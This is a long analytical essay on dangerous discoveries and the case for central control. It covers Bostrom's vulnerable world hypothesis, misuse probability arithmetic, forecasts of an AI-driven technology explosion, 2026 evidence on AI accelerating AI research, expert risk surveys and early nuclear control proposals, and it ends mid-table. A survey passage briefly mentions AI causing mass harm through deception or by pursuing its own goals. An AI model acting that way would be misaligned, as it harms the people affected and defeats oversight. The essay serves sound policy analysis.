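# Dangerous Technological Discoveries and the Case for Central Control

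## The argument from dangerous discoveries to central control

Many technologies are *dual-use*, meaning that people can use them for good or for serious harm. Nuclear physics led to power stations and to bombs, and a biologist who knows how to weaken a virus for a vaccine knows something about how to strengthen one. Societies mostly let people have such technologies and deal with the harm afterwards, through police, courts and insurance. Some philosophers and security analysts doubt that this can last. Research may one day enable a small group or a single person to cause a catastrophe worse than a world war. If so, they argue, the most powerful technology belongs under *central control*, which is any arrangement in which one or a few bodies decide who may know, hold or use it.

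The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early form of the worry about dangerous discoveries to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest statement of it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). AI has made the question more urgent because it could bring on a *technology explosion*, a period in which AI-driven research makes technology advance many times faster than under human research alone. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that the main danger of superhuman AI is the power it would confer and the barriers to dangerous technology it would lower. He considers whether machines escape human control less important.

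In steps, the argument is as follows.

1. If research continues, someone will eventually discover a capability with which a small group or one person can cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can undo a discovery, and knowledge of it tends to spread.
3. Among a large enough number of people with access, at least one will misuse it.
4. Defences will come too late, or will be too weak, to make misuse survivable.
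5. A central body can keep the number of people with access small.
6. That body is less likely to cause a catastrophe of its own than the many people it shuts out.
7. So a central body should control access to such capabilities, if possible before they exist.

Bostrom supplies most of the reasoning for steps 1 to 4. He takes no position on step 6, though he names several ways strong central powers could go wrong.

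### The urn and "easy nukes"

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A *black ball* is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, and Bostrom attributes this to luck because nobody's technology policy has been careful enough to explain it.

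Bostrom's main illustration begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Fissile material is therefore a *chokepoint*, meaning a scarce material, machine or service that the technology requires and through which governments can control it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had no chokepoint, and a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make one.

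Szilard would have needed to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have done so. If he told his colleagues nothing, they would keep publishing, but explaining why they should stop would spread the idea. (Bostrom calls a risk that arises from spreading true information an *information hazard*.) If the American government then banned nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, physicists shut out of their field would try to guess the reason. Some would guess correctly, and a few of those would want to show that they knew. Foreign scientists would make the same discovery independently. The government could try to confiscate the materials, but broken glass is everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are still destroyed, and the survivors live with police raids, paid informants and on-the-spot execution for possessing banned materials.

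The barrier that prevented this was less obvious than one might think. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculated that the energy in a nuclear explosion would cost roughly $50,000 per kiloton at wholesale electricity prices. The difficulty of making fissile material, rather than the cost of energy, protected everyone, and nobody in 1933 could have known that it would.

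### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is, informally, the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if "technological development continues", people will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

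Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to identify the level of harm at which even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept more of either.

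Bostrom describes the present world order as a *semi-anarchic default condition* with three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns. The world has limited capacity for global governance, so states have no dependable way to solve problems that affect their vital security. Motives also vary widely. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

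He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In type 1, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His example is easy nukes. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to create this vulnerability. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but civilisation probably wouldn't survive if the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that kills billions.

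In type 2a, powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever superpower struck first would then have survived fairly well, and fear alone could have started the war. In type 2b, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. This would happen if the climate were so sensitive that ordinary emissions warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.

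Type 0 is an accident in which well-meaning, well-coordinated people go ahead with a technology because they have misjudged a hidden risk. Bostrom's example is a particle accelerator experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into strange matter. Physicists put the chance of this at practically zero, but physicists have been wrong before. American weapons designers predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people (Nielsen, *Which Future?*, 2026).

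The case for control depends on the type, because *nonproliferation*, the policy of limiting how many actors hold a dangerous capability, helps mainly with type 1. It does not help when two nuclear powers each fear the other's first strike, and a single holder can cause a type 0 accident even while acting responsibly.

### The arithmetic of access

Step 3 of the argument has a simple mathematical core. Let N people have access to a technology, and let each misuse it in a given year with probability p. One person refrains with probability 1 − p. If the N people decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the chance of at least one misuse in the year is

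1 − (1 − p)^N.

Over T years the exponent becomes N × T. For small p the result is very close to 1 − e^(−pNT), so only the product of p, N and T matters. Bostrom likewise argues that when many actors can each act alone, the probability that at least one will do so approaches 1 as their number grows.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if a million people have access and p is 1 in 10 million per year, then pNT over a decade is 1 and the chance of misuse is about 63 per cent. Cutting access to a thousand people lowers that chance to about 0.1 per cent. The value of p is a guess, though not an absurd one. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, and if each of them acted once within ten years, p would be about 1 in 10 million.

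Central control may reduce the danger from discoveries, but it also creates a danger of *power concentration*, in which one person, company or state gains so much capability that others can no longer check it. If the controller has a 1 per cent chance each year of abusing its power catastrophically, the chance that it does so within a decade is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent.

| Yearly chance of misuse per person (p) | Open access, 1 million people | Restricted access, 1,000 people | Restricted access, counting abuse by the controller |
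|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 63% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| 1 in 100 million | 9.5% | 0.01% | 9.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.0% | 0.001% | 9.6% |

*Illustrative chances of at least one catastrophe in ten years.*

If p is 1 in 10 million, control is much safer. If it is 1 in a billion, open access is safer by a factor of nearly ten. The two break even at around 1 in 100 million. Nobody has measured p for this kind of technology, and honest estimates could easily fall on either side of the break-even point. The 1 per cent for the controller is just as uncertain, and control can pass to different people. Bostrom recalls that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The table also counts a misuse and an abuse as equally bad, which they may not be.

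The formula relies on assumptions that real cases break, including that each person acts independently. Bostrom expects that one attack would give other people the idea, and a war or a new ideology could motivate many people at once. For a given average p, this dependence makes it somewhat less likely that anyone misuses the technology, but more likely that many people do if one does.

The argument also assumes that p is constant. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that experience can turn people into members of the apocalyptic residual, and he thinks totalitarian rule does this to many. (Ye Wenjie, in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien invasion.) Creeping surveillance could therefore enlarge the group it is meant to stop. Ćirković supports this with the novel and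 the literature on totalitarian regimes, so the size of the effect is unknown. It would have to be large to cancel the gain from restriction alone. If restriction cut the number of people with access from a million to a thousand, p could rise tenfold and the chance of misuse over a decade would still be only about 1 per cent.

The formula's most important omission is defence. If defenders stop 99 attempts out of 100, the effective p falls from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, and the comparison favours openness instead of control. A technology's *offence–defence balance* is how much harm attackers can do with it compared with how much defenders can use it to prevent. This balance can shift during the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Openness may itself improve defence by letting more people work on countermeasures. Bostrom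 mentions this as a reason someone might give for publishing a dangerous secret.

The amount of misuse needed to cause devastation is also uncertain. Halving p in the formula's 63 per cent case brings the risk down to 39 per cent, but Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next black ball would be. One user might be able to kill a million people, or a billion, or everyone. If the number of willing users needed for devastation could lie anywhere in a range spanning three to six powers of ten, halving the number who are willing changes the odds only slightly.

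### Degrees of central control

Secrecy is the mildest form of central control. It can be temporary, as in *coordinated disclosure*, where someone who finds a weakness tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Bostrom rates secrecy poorly as a lasting solution because other people can make the same discovery.

Licensed access goes further by letting only approved people use a technology that exists openly. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. AI developers face a similar choice. They can release an *open-weight model*, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify, or keep a *closed model*, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service or not at all.

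The next option is monopoly, where a single body holds the technology. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has sketched an extreme case in which one agency has exclusive access to everything invented after 1950. The agency would not need to watch everybody. It would mostly have to guard factories, chip plants and data centres, and look for groups of hundreds trying to build a parallel industry. Christiano offered this as a world one can imagine, and denied that anyone should strive for it. *Surveil things, not people* (Christiano, 2018) responds to the worry that one person's share of humanity's resources may some day be enough to destroy the world.

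The most extreme measures are worldwide surveillance and a global authority able to overrule states, which Bostrom considers the only ones that would protect against every type of black ball.

Milder degrees of central control have a mixed record. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews past attempts to ban or restrict technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when decisions and enforcement happen at a single point. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small hidden places, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many parties have a say. None of the bans worked completely. This is a problem for the argument, because type 1 technologies are by definition cheap and easy. Short of surveillance, central control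 works best on technologies with a chokepoint, which are also the ones that the fewest people could misuse.

### Whether controlling AI would be enough

Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, argued that solving AI control would only be "delaying the inevitable" need for global coordination. By "AI control" he meant getting AI systems to do what their operators want, not central control over who has them. If societies learn to stop everyone from using destructive technologies before powerful AI arrives, they can also stop anyone from building unsafe AI. If they never learn this, some later invention will destroy them even if the AI does exactly what its operators ask.

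Christiano still thought the work very valuable, and he gave a critic a rough model of why. Let P1 be the probability that the world coordinates before dangerous AI, and P2 the probability that it does so before the next destructive technology after that. Solving AI control is worth 1 − P1 if no such technology follows, and P2 − P1 if one does. Christiano judged the second quantity to be at least half the first, which means that a world that had failed to coordinate before AI would have at least an even chance of doing so before the next destructive technology. The critic found this very optimistic. Christiano's essay had argued only that AI could help coordination as much as it helps destruction, and it is hard to get from that claim to even odds.

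### How far the hypothesis can be tested

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical and doubts that technology is moving the world towards anything like easy nukes.

The hypothesis is that a black ball exists and that research will reach it. Bostrom also proposed the technology completion conjecture, a bold general principle that supports the second claim. According to this conjecture, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Sandberg gives examples, such as Leonardo da Vinci's airscrew, which became the helicopter a few centuries later. He grants that the conjecture cannot be strictly true, because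 the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so nobody will ever build even some fairly simple ones. Nielsen goes further and expects most possible technologies to remain undiscovered, however much intelligence people bring to the search.

Sandberg calls the objection uninteresting because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation can get a capability once somebody wants it. The incompleteness of the search isn't reassuring because, as Nielsen points out, people don't search at random. Over billions of years, chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, but an adversary who understood water deeply could search directly for a dangerous one.

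Ćirković uses the same observation to object to the urn metaphor. Technologies depend on one another in ways that experts can trace, he argues, but drawing balls blindly makes invention look essentially random, so surveillance and policing after the fact seem to be the only options left. He compares the situation to a broken-down car, which baffles its owner but is a routine job for a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together. He proposes mapping the tree of possible technologies, finding the black balls and leaving them in the urn.

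Bostrom had already conceded part of this. He suggests that the balls' texture could hint at their colour, and that elastic bands could link some balls so that pulling one out drags others along. A fuller map would help a government decide what to restrict. It would also be a serious information hazard, because a member of the apocalyptic residual would most want a list of black balls with directions for reaching them. Ćirković does not address this problem.

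Whether black balls exist at all is an even harder question. Nielsen calls the worst of them "recipes for ruin", meaning recipes that are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and nearly ungovernable. To show that such a recipe could stay hidden, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once their chemists understand this, someone with a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the whole landscape alight. The inhabitants could have learned almost nothing about this danger from their long history without disaster. Nielsen made only a few basic checks of the chemistry.

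Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up even if governance stays as it is, and he allows for a continuum between the two. No ordinary test can show where humanity falls on that continuum. The invention of a cheap way to destroy the world would refute the friendly hypothesis, but it would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. People therefore rely on intuitions shaped by their training. Nielsen suspects that physicists and chemists, who have seen simple rules produce chain reactions and superfluids, take hidden dangers more seriously than most people do. He long assumed a friendly world but now doubts it, chiefly because fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics would all have been hard to predict.

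He also came to think that the same discovery could be a black ball in one society and a grey one in another, because its danger depends on the society as well as on the laws of physics. A pathogen's power to cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems of the people exposed to it, and a fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building laws.

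## The forecast of a technology explosion driven by AI

Fire engines and building codes let cities survive fires, but they took centuries to develop. A technology explosion would leave far less time to develop such protections. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a detailed case for expecting one. They think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

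"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates such an explosion with a thought experiment in which the century after 1925 is compressed into a decade. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would think no faster, so the effect would be the same as if technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. During the Covid pandemic, American regulators met to consider emergency use of the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings may have been one reason.

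MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three explosions. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems rapidly become more capable and more numerous. If those systems do research, a *technology explosion* follows. In an *industrial explosion*, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, so human labour no longer limits production. Output might then double every few years, or even every few months. Each explosion could stall before it sets off the next, because even very capable AI researchers may have to wait for experiments, and building new machines in large numbers takes time after they are designed.

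### How fast AI research effort grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure *AI research effort* by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much as the AI systems do. It grows when AI systems improve, when they become cheaper to run and when companies buy more computers to run them on. In early 2025, developers were increasing the computing power used for their largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms meant that each year the same result took about a third as much computing power. Together these gains let a model of a given ability run at roughly a tenth of the previous year's cost. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 10 by 2.5 gives 25-fold growth in AI research effort each year.

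The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. The claim that AI research effort grows 600 times faster rests on twenty-five-fold annual growth, which is an increase of 2,400 per cent. While AI's contribution is small, even growth this fast adds little to the total. The forecast therefore starts from parity, the point at which AI systems collectively contribute as much research thinking as humans do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could well come within one.

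They give two scenarios for the ten years after parity.

| Yearly growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5× | 5× |
| Computing power for running AI | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | 5× | 25× |
| **AI research effort over ten years** | **about 10 million×** | **about 100 trillion×** |

The aggressive scenario, unlike the conservative one, includes a software feedback loop. AI systems improve the algorithms used to build the next AI systems, which are then better at improving algorithms. For the loop to accelerate, each doubling of research effort must yield at least a doubling of software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this roughly even odds.

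### The calculation behind "a century in a decade"

To turn research effort into technological progress, they use a standard equation from growth economics. Let A be the level of technology, S the amount of research effort and α a constant. Then

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ is below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above 0 because researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from estimates that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues made for 1930 to 2015. When S grows at a steady rate g, technology eventually grows at λg/β. With g at 4 per cent, that is 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

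A century in a decade means ten times that rate. Research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, and must then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep pace as ideas become harder to find. Over ten years, 1.4^10 is about 29, and 21.5 × 29 is about 620. Without the initial jump, effort must roughly double every year, which makes about 1,000-fold over the decade. The conservative scenario supplies ten million-fold, which by their calculation buys more than 300 years of progress. (A later passage gives the lower figure as ten billion-fold, which does not match their own table.)

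The shortcut is slightly optimistic. Under an exact solution for steady growth, a century's progress requires about 2,700 times as much effort, and the conservative scenario yields about 280 years of progress, which is still a large surplus.

The claim that the forecast also holds if computing stops scaling is only partly true. In the conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, but the computing power for running finished models still doubles every year. If that growth stopped too, only the 10,000-fold gain from better algorithms would remain. This is more than 2,700, but leaves little margin for anything the equation omits.

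### Laboratories and factories as bottlenecks

The equation counts only thinking, but research also needs equipment, materials and people to handle them, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and raise their requirement to 10,000-fold. They also sketch an equation in which thinking counts for 70 per cent of research effort and physical inputs for 30 per cent, roughly matching labour's share of research spending. With this equation, the requirement is about 80,000-fold if laboratories don't grow at all. The conservative scenario easily meets that, but better algorithms alone would not.

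Even this version is optimistic, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. The economist Philip Trammell suggested a more pessimistic one to MacAskill and Moorhouse. As the number of researchers grows, they run out of tasks they can do in parallel, until nearly all of them are waiting for experiments that must happen one after another. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. On this assumption, ten million times the effort makes technology grow by 19.6 per cent a year, which is still above the roughly 15 per cent needed for a century of progress in a decade on the baseline used in that calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once ideas also become harder to find. In the main text they still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

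One of their replies is that overall progress depends on the average field, and the slowest fields cannot hold back the rest. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could produce a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. This reply supports the forecast more than the argument about dangerous discoveries, because a century of progress made up mostly of theorems would be much less dangerous than one that included new pathogens.

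They also reply that abundant reasoning would improve experiments. If experiments are scarce, millions of years' worth of thought can go into choosing and analysing each one. They expect the shortage to draw money into laboratories, where AI systems might direct human workers at first and robots could take over later. More laboratories and better-chosen experiments would not remove Trammell's difficulty, because some experiments would still have to be run in sequence.

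Factories are a separate bottleneck, since a discovery may need mass production before it matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human workers to build the first capable robots, so industrial growth would start gradually and speed up once robots could replace those workers.

### Evidence from AI research in 2026

When MacAskill and Moorhouse published their forecast in March 2025, AI was doing little AI research. By 2026 it was doing much more, but the amount of code it writes is a poor measure of how much it helps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

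METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more informative because it measures the models' progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

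The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's finding on bottlenecks, which is the point that matters most for a technology explosion. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also thought those models might already have crossed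 the company's early warning threshold.

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. This work requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra settles on about ten times because ideas also get harder to find.

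A tenfold increase in labour may have only doubled progress, even in a field with no wet laboratories. This gap partly reflects Cotra's own assumption about how much experiments matter. The only independent support she cites is Anthropic employees' informal estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which published MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, thinks METR's findings count against the view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). The findings do not test the milder view, which he considers more plausible, that computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but says that whether progress accelerates after that "could still go either way".

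The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a bolder forecast. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. One of the group's simpler methods extends the trend in a graph that Anthropic shared of its progress in automating its own research and development, which puts the superhuman researcher in late 2027. But a company can automate many tasks without moving much faster. The group's biggest piece of evidence was METR's report, from which it inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, so the new forecast can't count as independent confirmation of METR's finding. Less than three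 months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent. Such a large miss is a reason to distrust the precision of any date, early or late.

All of this assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that METR was carrying out its assessment at the time.

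### From mathematics to physical experiments

Discoveries can come suddenly in mathematics and computer science, because much of the research can advance through reasoning alone. Proofs are especially well suited to AI, since checking them requires no laboratory and a computer can verify a formal proof line by line.

Such discoveries would be hard to contain. Suppose two companies with similarly able AI systems work on the same problem and both solve it within weeks. Either can keep the answer secret only until the other publishes, so control by one company would not be enough. Bostrom doubts that secrecy can last, and in this case it would end much sooner.

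Biology also has some problems that AI can solve mostly by computation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Where a field has plenty of data or a reliable simulation, AI can make many experiments unnecessary. But it can't shorten the years it takes to find out whether a drug harms people after long use, and particle physicists still need an accelerator. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to speed up some fields more than others.

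METR's finding should not be applied directly to technology as a whole, because it covers work with clear answers at a company whose experiments run on its own computers. The speed-up could apply fairly well to finding software flaws. For physical weapons, it would more likely shorten planning than testing and production, so governments would have some time to respond and would still have chokepoints to control.

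### Destructive power and the likelihood of its use

MacAskill and Moorhouse list four kinds of destructive technology that a technology explosion could bring, all of them physical. One is new bioweapons. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and they think a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth unless societies had prepared substantially. Another is drone swarms. One lethal insect-sized drone for every person alive would fit into a large aircraft hangar, and attacking with drones is currently much cheaper than defending against them.

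Nuclear arsenals could also become much larger if the industrial base grew to many times its present size. The destructive power of the world's explosives rose about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with present stockpiles but much more likely with vastly larger ones. The last item is atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology in which machines would build objects by placing reactive molecules in exact positions. It could produce medicines and computer chips, as well as the other weapons on the list and some new ones. Living cells build proteins with comparable precision, which proves that some version is possible, but not that anyone will have a general-purpose machine within a decade.

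The list supports the claim that destructive power will grow, but it doesn't show that anyone will use that power. Nuclear arsenals grew enormously after 1945, yet no state has used nuclear weapons in war since that year. MacAskill and Moorhouse give separate reasons to expect use to become more likely. If one state developed an effective missile defence, it could strike first without fearing retaliation, and a rival that saw this coming might attack before the defence was ready. A leading power that expected another to overtake it might also go to war while it was still ahead. Cheaper and simpler bioweapons would also raise the risk by increasing the number of people with access in the misuse formula.

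Central control would help most with that last danger. It would do little about a state enlarging its own arsenal, and it could worsen the fear between rivals if one of them were the controller. MacAskill and Moorhouse add a danger that comes from control itself. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could desert them, but an army of obedient machines would remove that check. They do not conclude that one body should hold the technology. They want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the most advanced AI, and they warn that a single national or company project could concentrate power even if it made competitors less reckless. (MacAskill has also outlined an international project.)

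### Faster defence and the total risk

AI would speed up defensive research too. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of better protective equipment and systems for tracking new pathogens. They nonetheless expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years. This may be partly because defences are harder to deploy than weapons. An attacker might need only one working weapon, while defenders have to fit lamps in millions of buildings. An industrial explosion would help with manufacturing the lamps, but they would still need approval from regulators who work at human speed.

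The total risk of a catastrophe can fall even if the yearly risk rises. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell show how faster progress can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. In their simplest case, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and civilisation has to pass through some dangerous stages to reach safer ones. Faster progress shortens the time spent in each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 1 per cent risk each year and lasts 50 years, the chance of surviving it is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. If technology advances ten times as fast, the stage lasts five years and the chance rises to about 95 per cent.

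In the fuller model, growth also makes people willing to pay more for safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so good policy shifts spending towards protection. The yearly risk can then rise at first and fall later.

The effect of speed depends on where the risk comes from. If each new discovery carries its own risk, as in Bostrom's urn, speed gives no benefit. Fifty discoveries with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each leave the same 61 per cent chance of survival whether they take fifty years or five. If defenders also need a fixed amount of time to respond to each discovery, faster discovery increases the risk. If it doubled the risk per discovery to 2 per cent, the chance of survival would fall to about 36 per cent. Getting through the dangerous stages quickly also brings no lasting benefit to a society that never reaches a safer one.

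The spending effect also assumes that governments notice the danger and act on it in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main worry is that human decisions will not speed up along with technology. If they are right, this assumption is least likely to hold when progress is fastest. Together, the two arguments support delaying particular discoveries until defences exist much more than they support slowing technology in general.

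### What experts expect by 2030

Researchers have no measured frequency for catastrophes of this kind, so they have asked experts to estimate the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. After three rounds, the experts' average estimate of the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5 per cent if companies and governments carried on as before, and 12 per cent with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

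The broad category of dangerous capabilities covers AI that could cause mass harm through abilities such as weapons development, hacking or deception, whether because people misuse it, it pursues its own goals or it fails. A separate category for weapons and cyberattacks scored 21 per cent, and centralisation of power scored 18 per cent. The uncertainty ranges of all three overlap, so the survey is not good evidence that dangerous capabilities pose a greater danger than whoever controls them. With precautions, centralisation of power still scored 11 per cent, nearly as high as dangerous capabilities.

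The survey defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. Losses from Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold, and the threshold for deaths is about a thousandth of the 1.2 billion in Bostrom's definition of devastation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have pictured different routes to catastrophe and different precautions, and they present the averages as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, participants estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The experts answered the survey before METR's assessment, so their answers do not take its findings into account.

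## Nuclear weapons: international ownership proposed, secrecy and safeguards adopted

Most of the technologies that the experts in that survey had to guess about do not exist yet, but nuclear weapons have existed for eighty years, and governments have tried several ways of containing them. The first and boldest attempt came in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that a world authority should control uranium from the mine onwards and run every plant able to make bomb material. The Soviet Union refused. Over the next three decades governments instead put together a mixture of secrecy, inspections, treaties and export controls, which they still rely on.

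### An authority that would own the mines

Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee on the problem in January 1946, with Dean Acheson as chairman. Five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, did most of the work. Their plan became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the consultant who influenced it most.

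In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan of banning atomic bombs and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. Much of nuclear fuel production is the same whether the owner wants electricity or weapons, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner intended. A single enrichment plant, which concentrates the kind of uranium that bombs require, would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists were working. Capable scientists would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research would not recognise a factory that used a new method.

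The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the dangerous stages and be the only body legally allowed to carry them out. A country opening its own uranium mine would be a "red light", whatever the uranium was for.

This relied on uranium being a chokepoint, because it is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron also worked, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. They divided the field as follows.

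| Only the Authority | Countries and companies, under licence |
|---|---|
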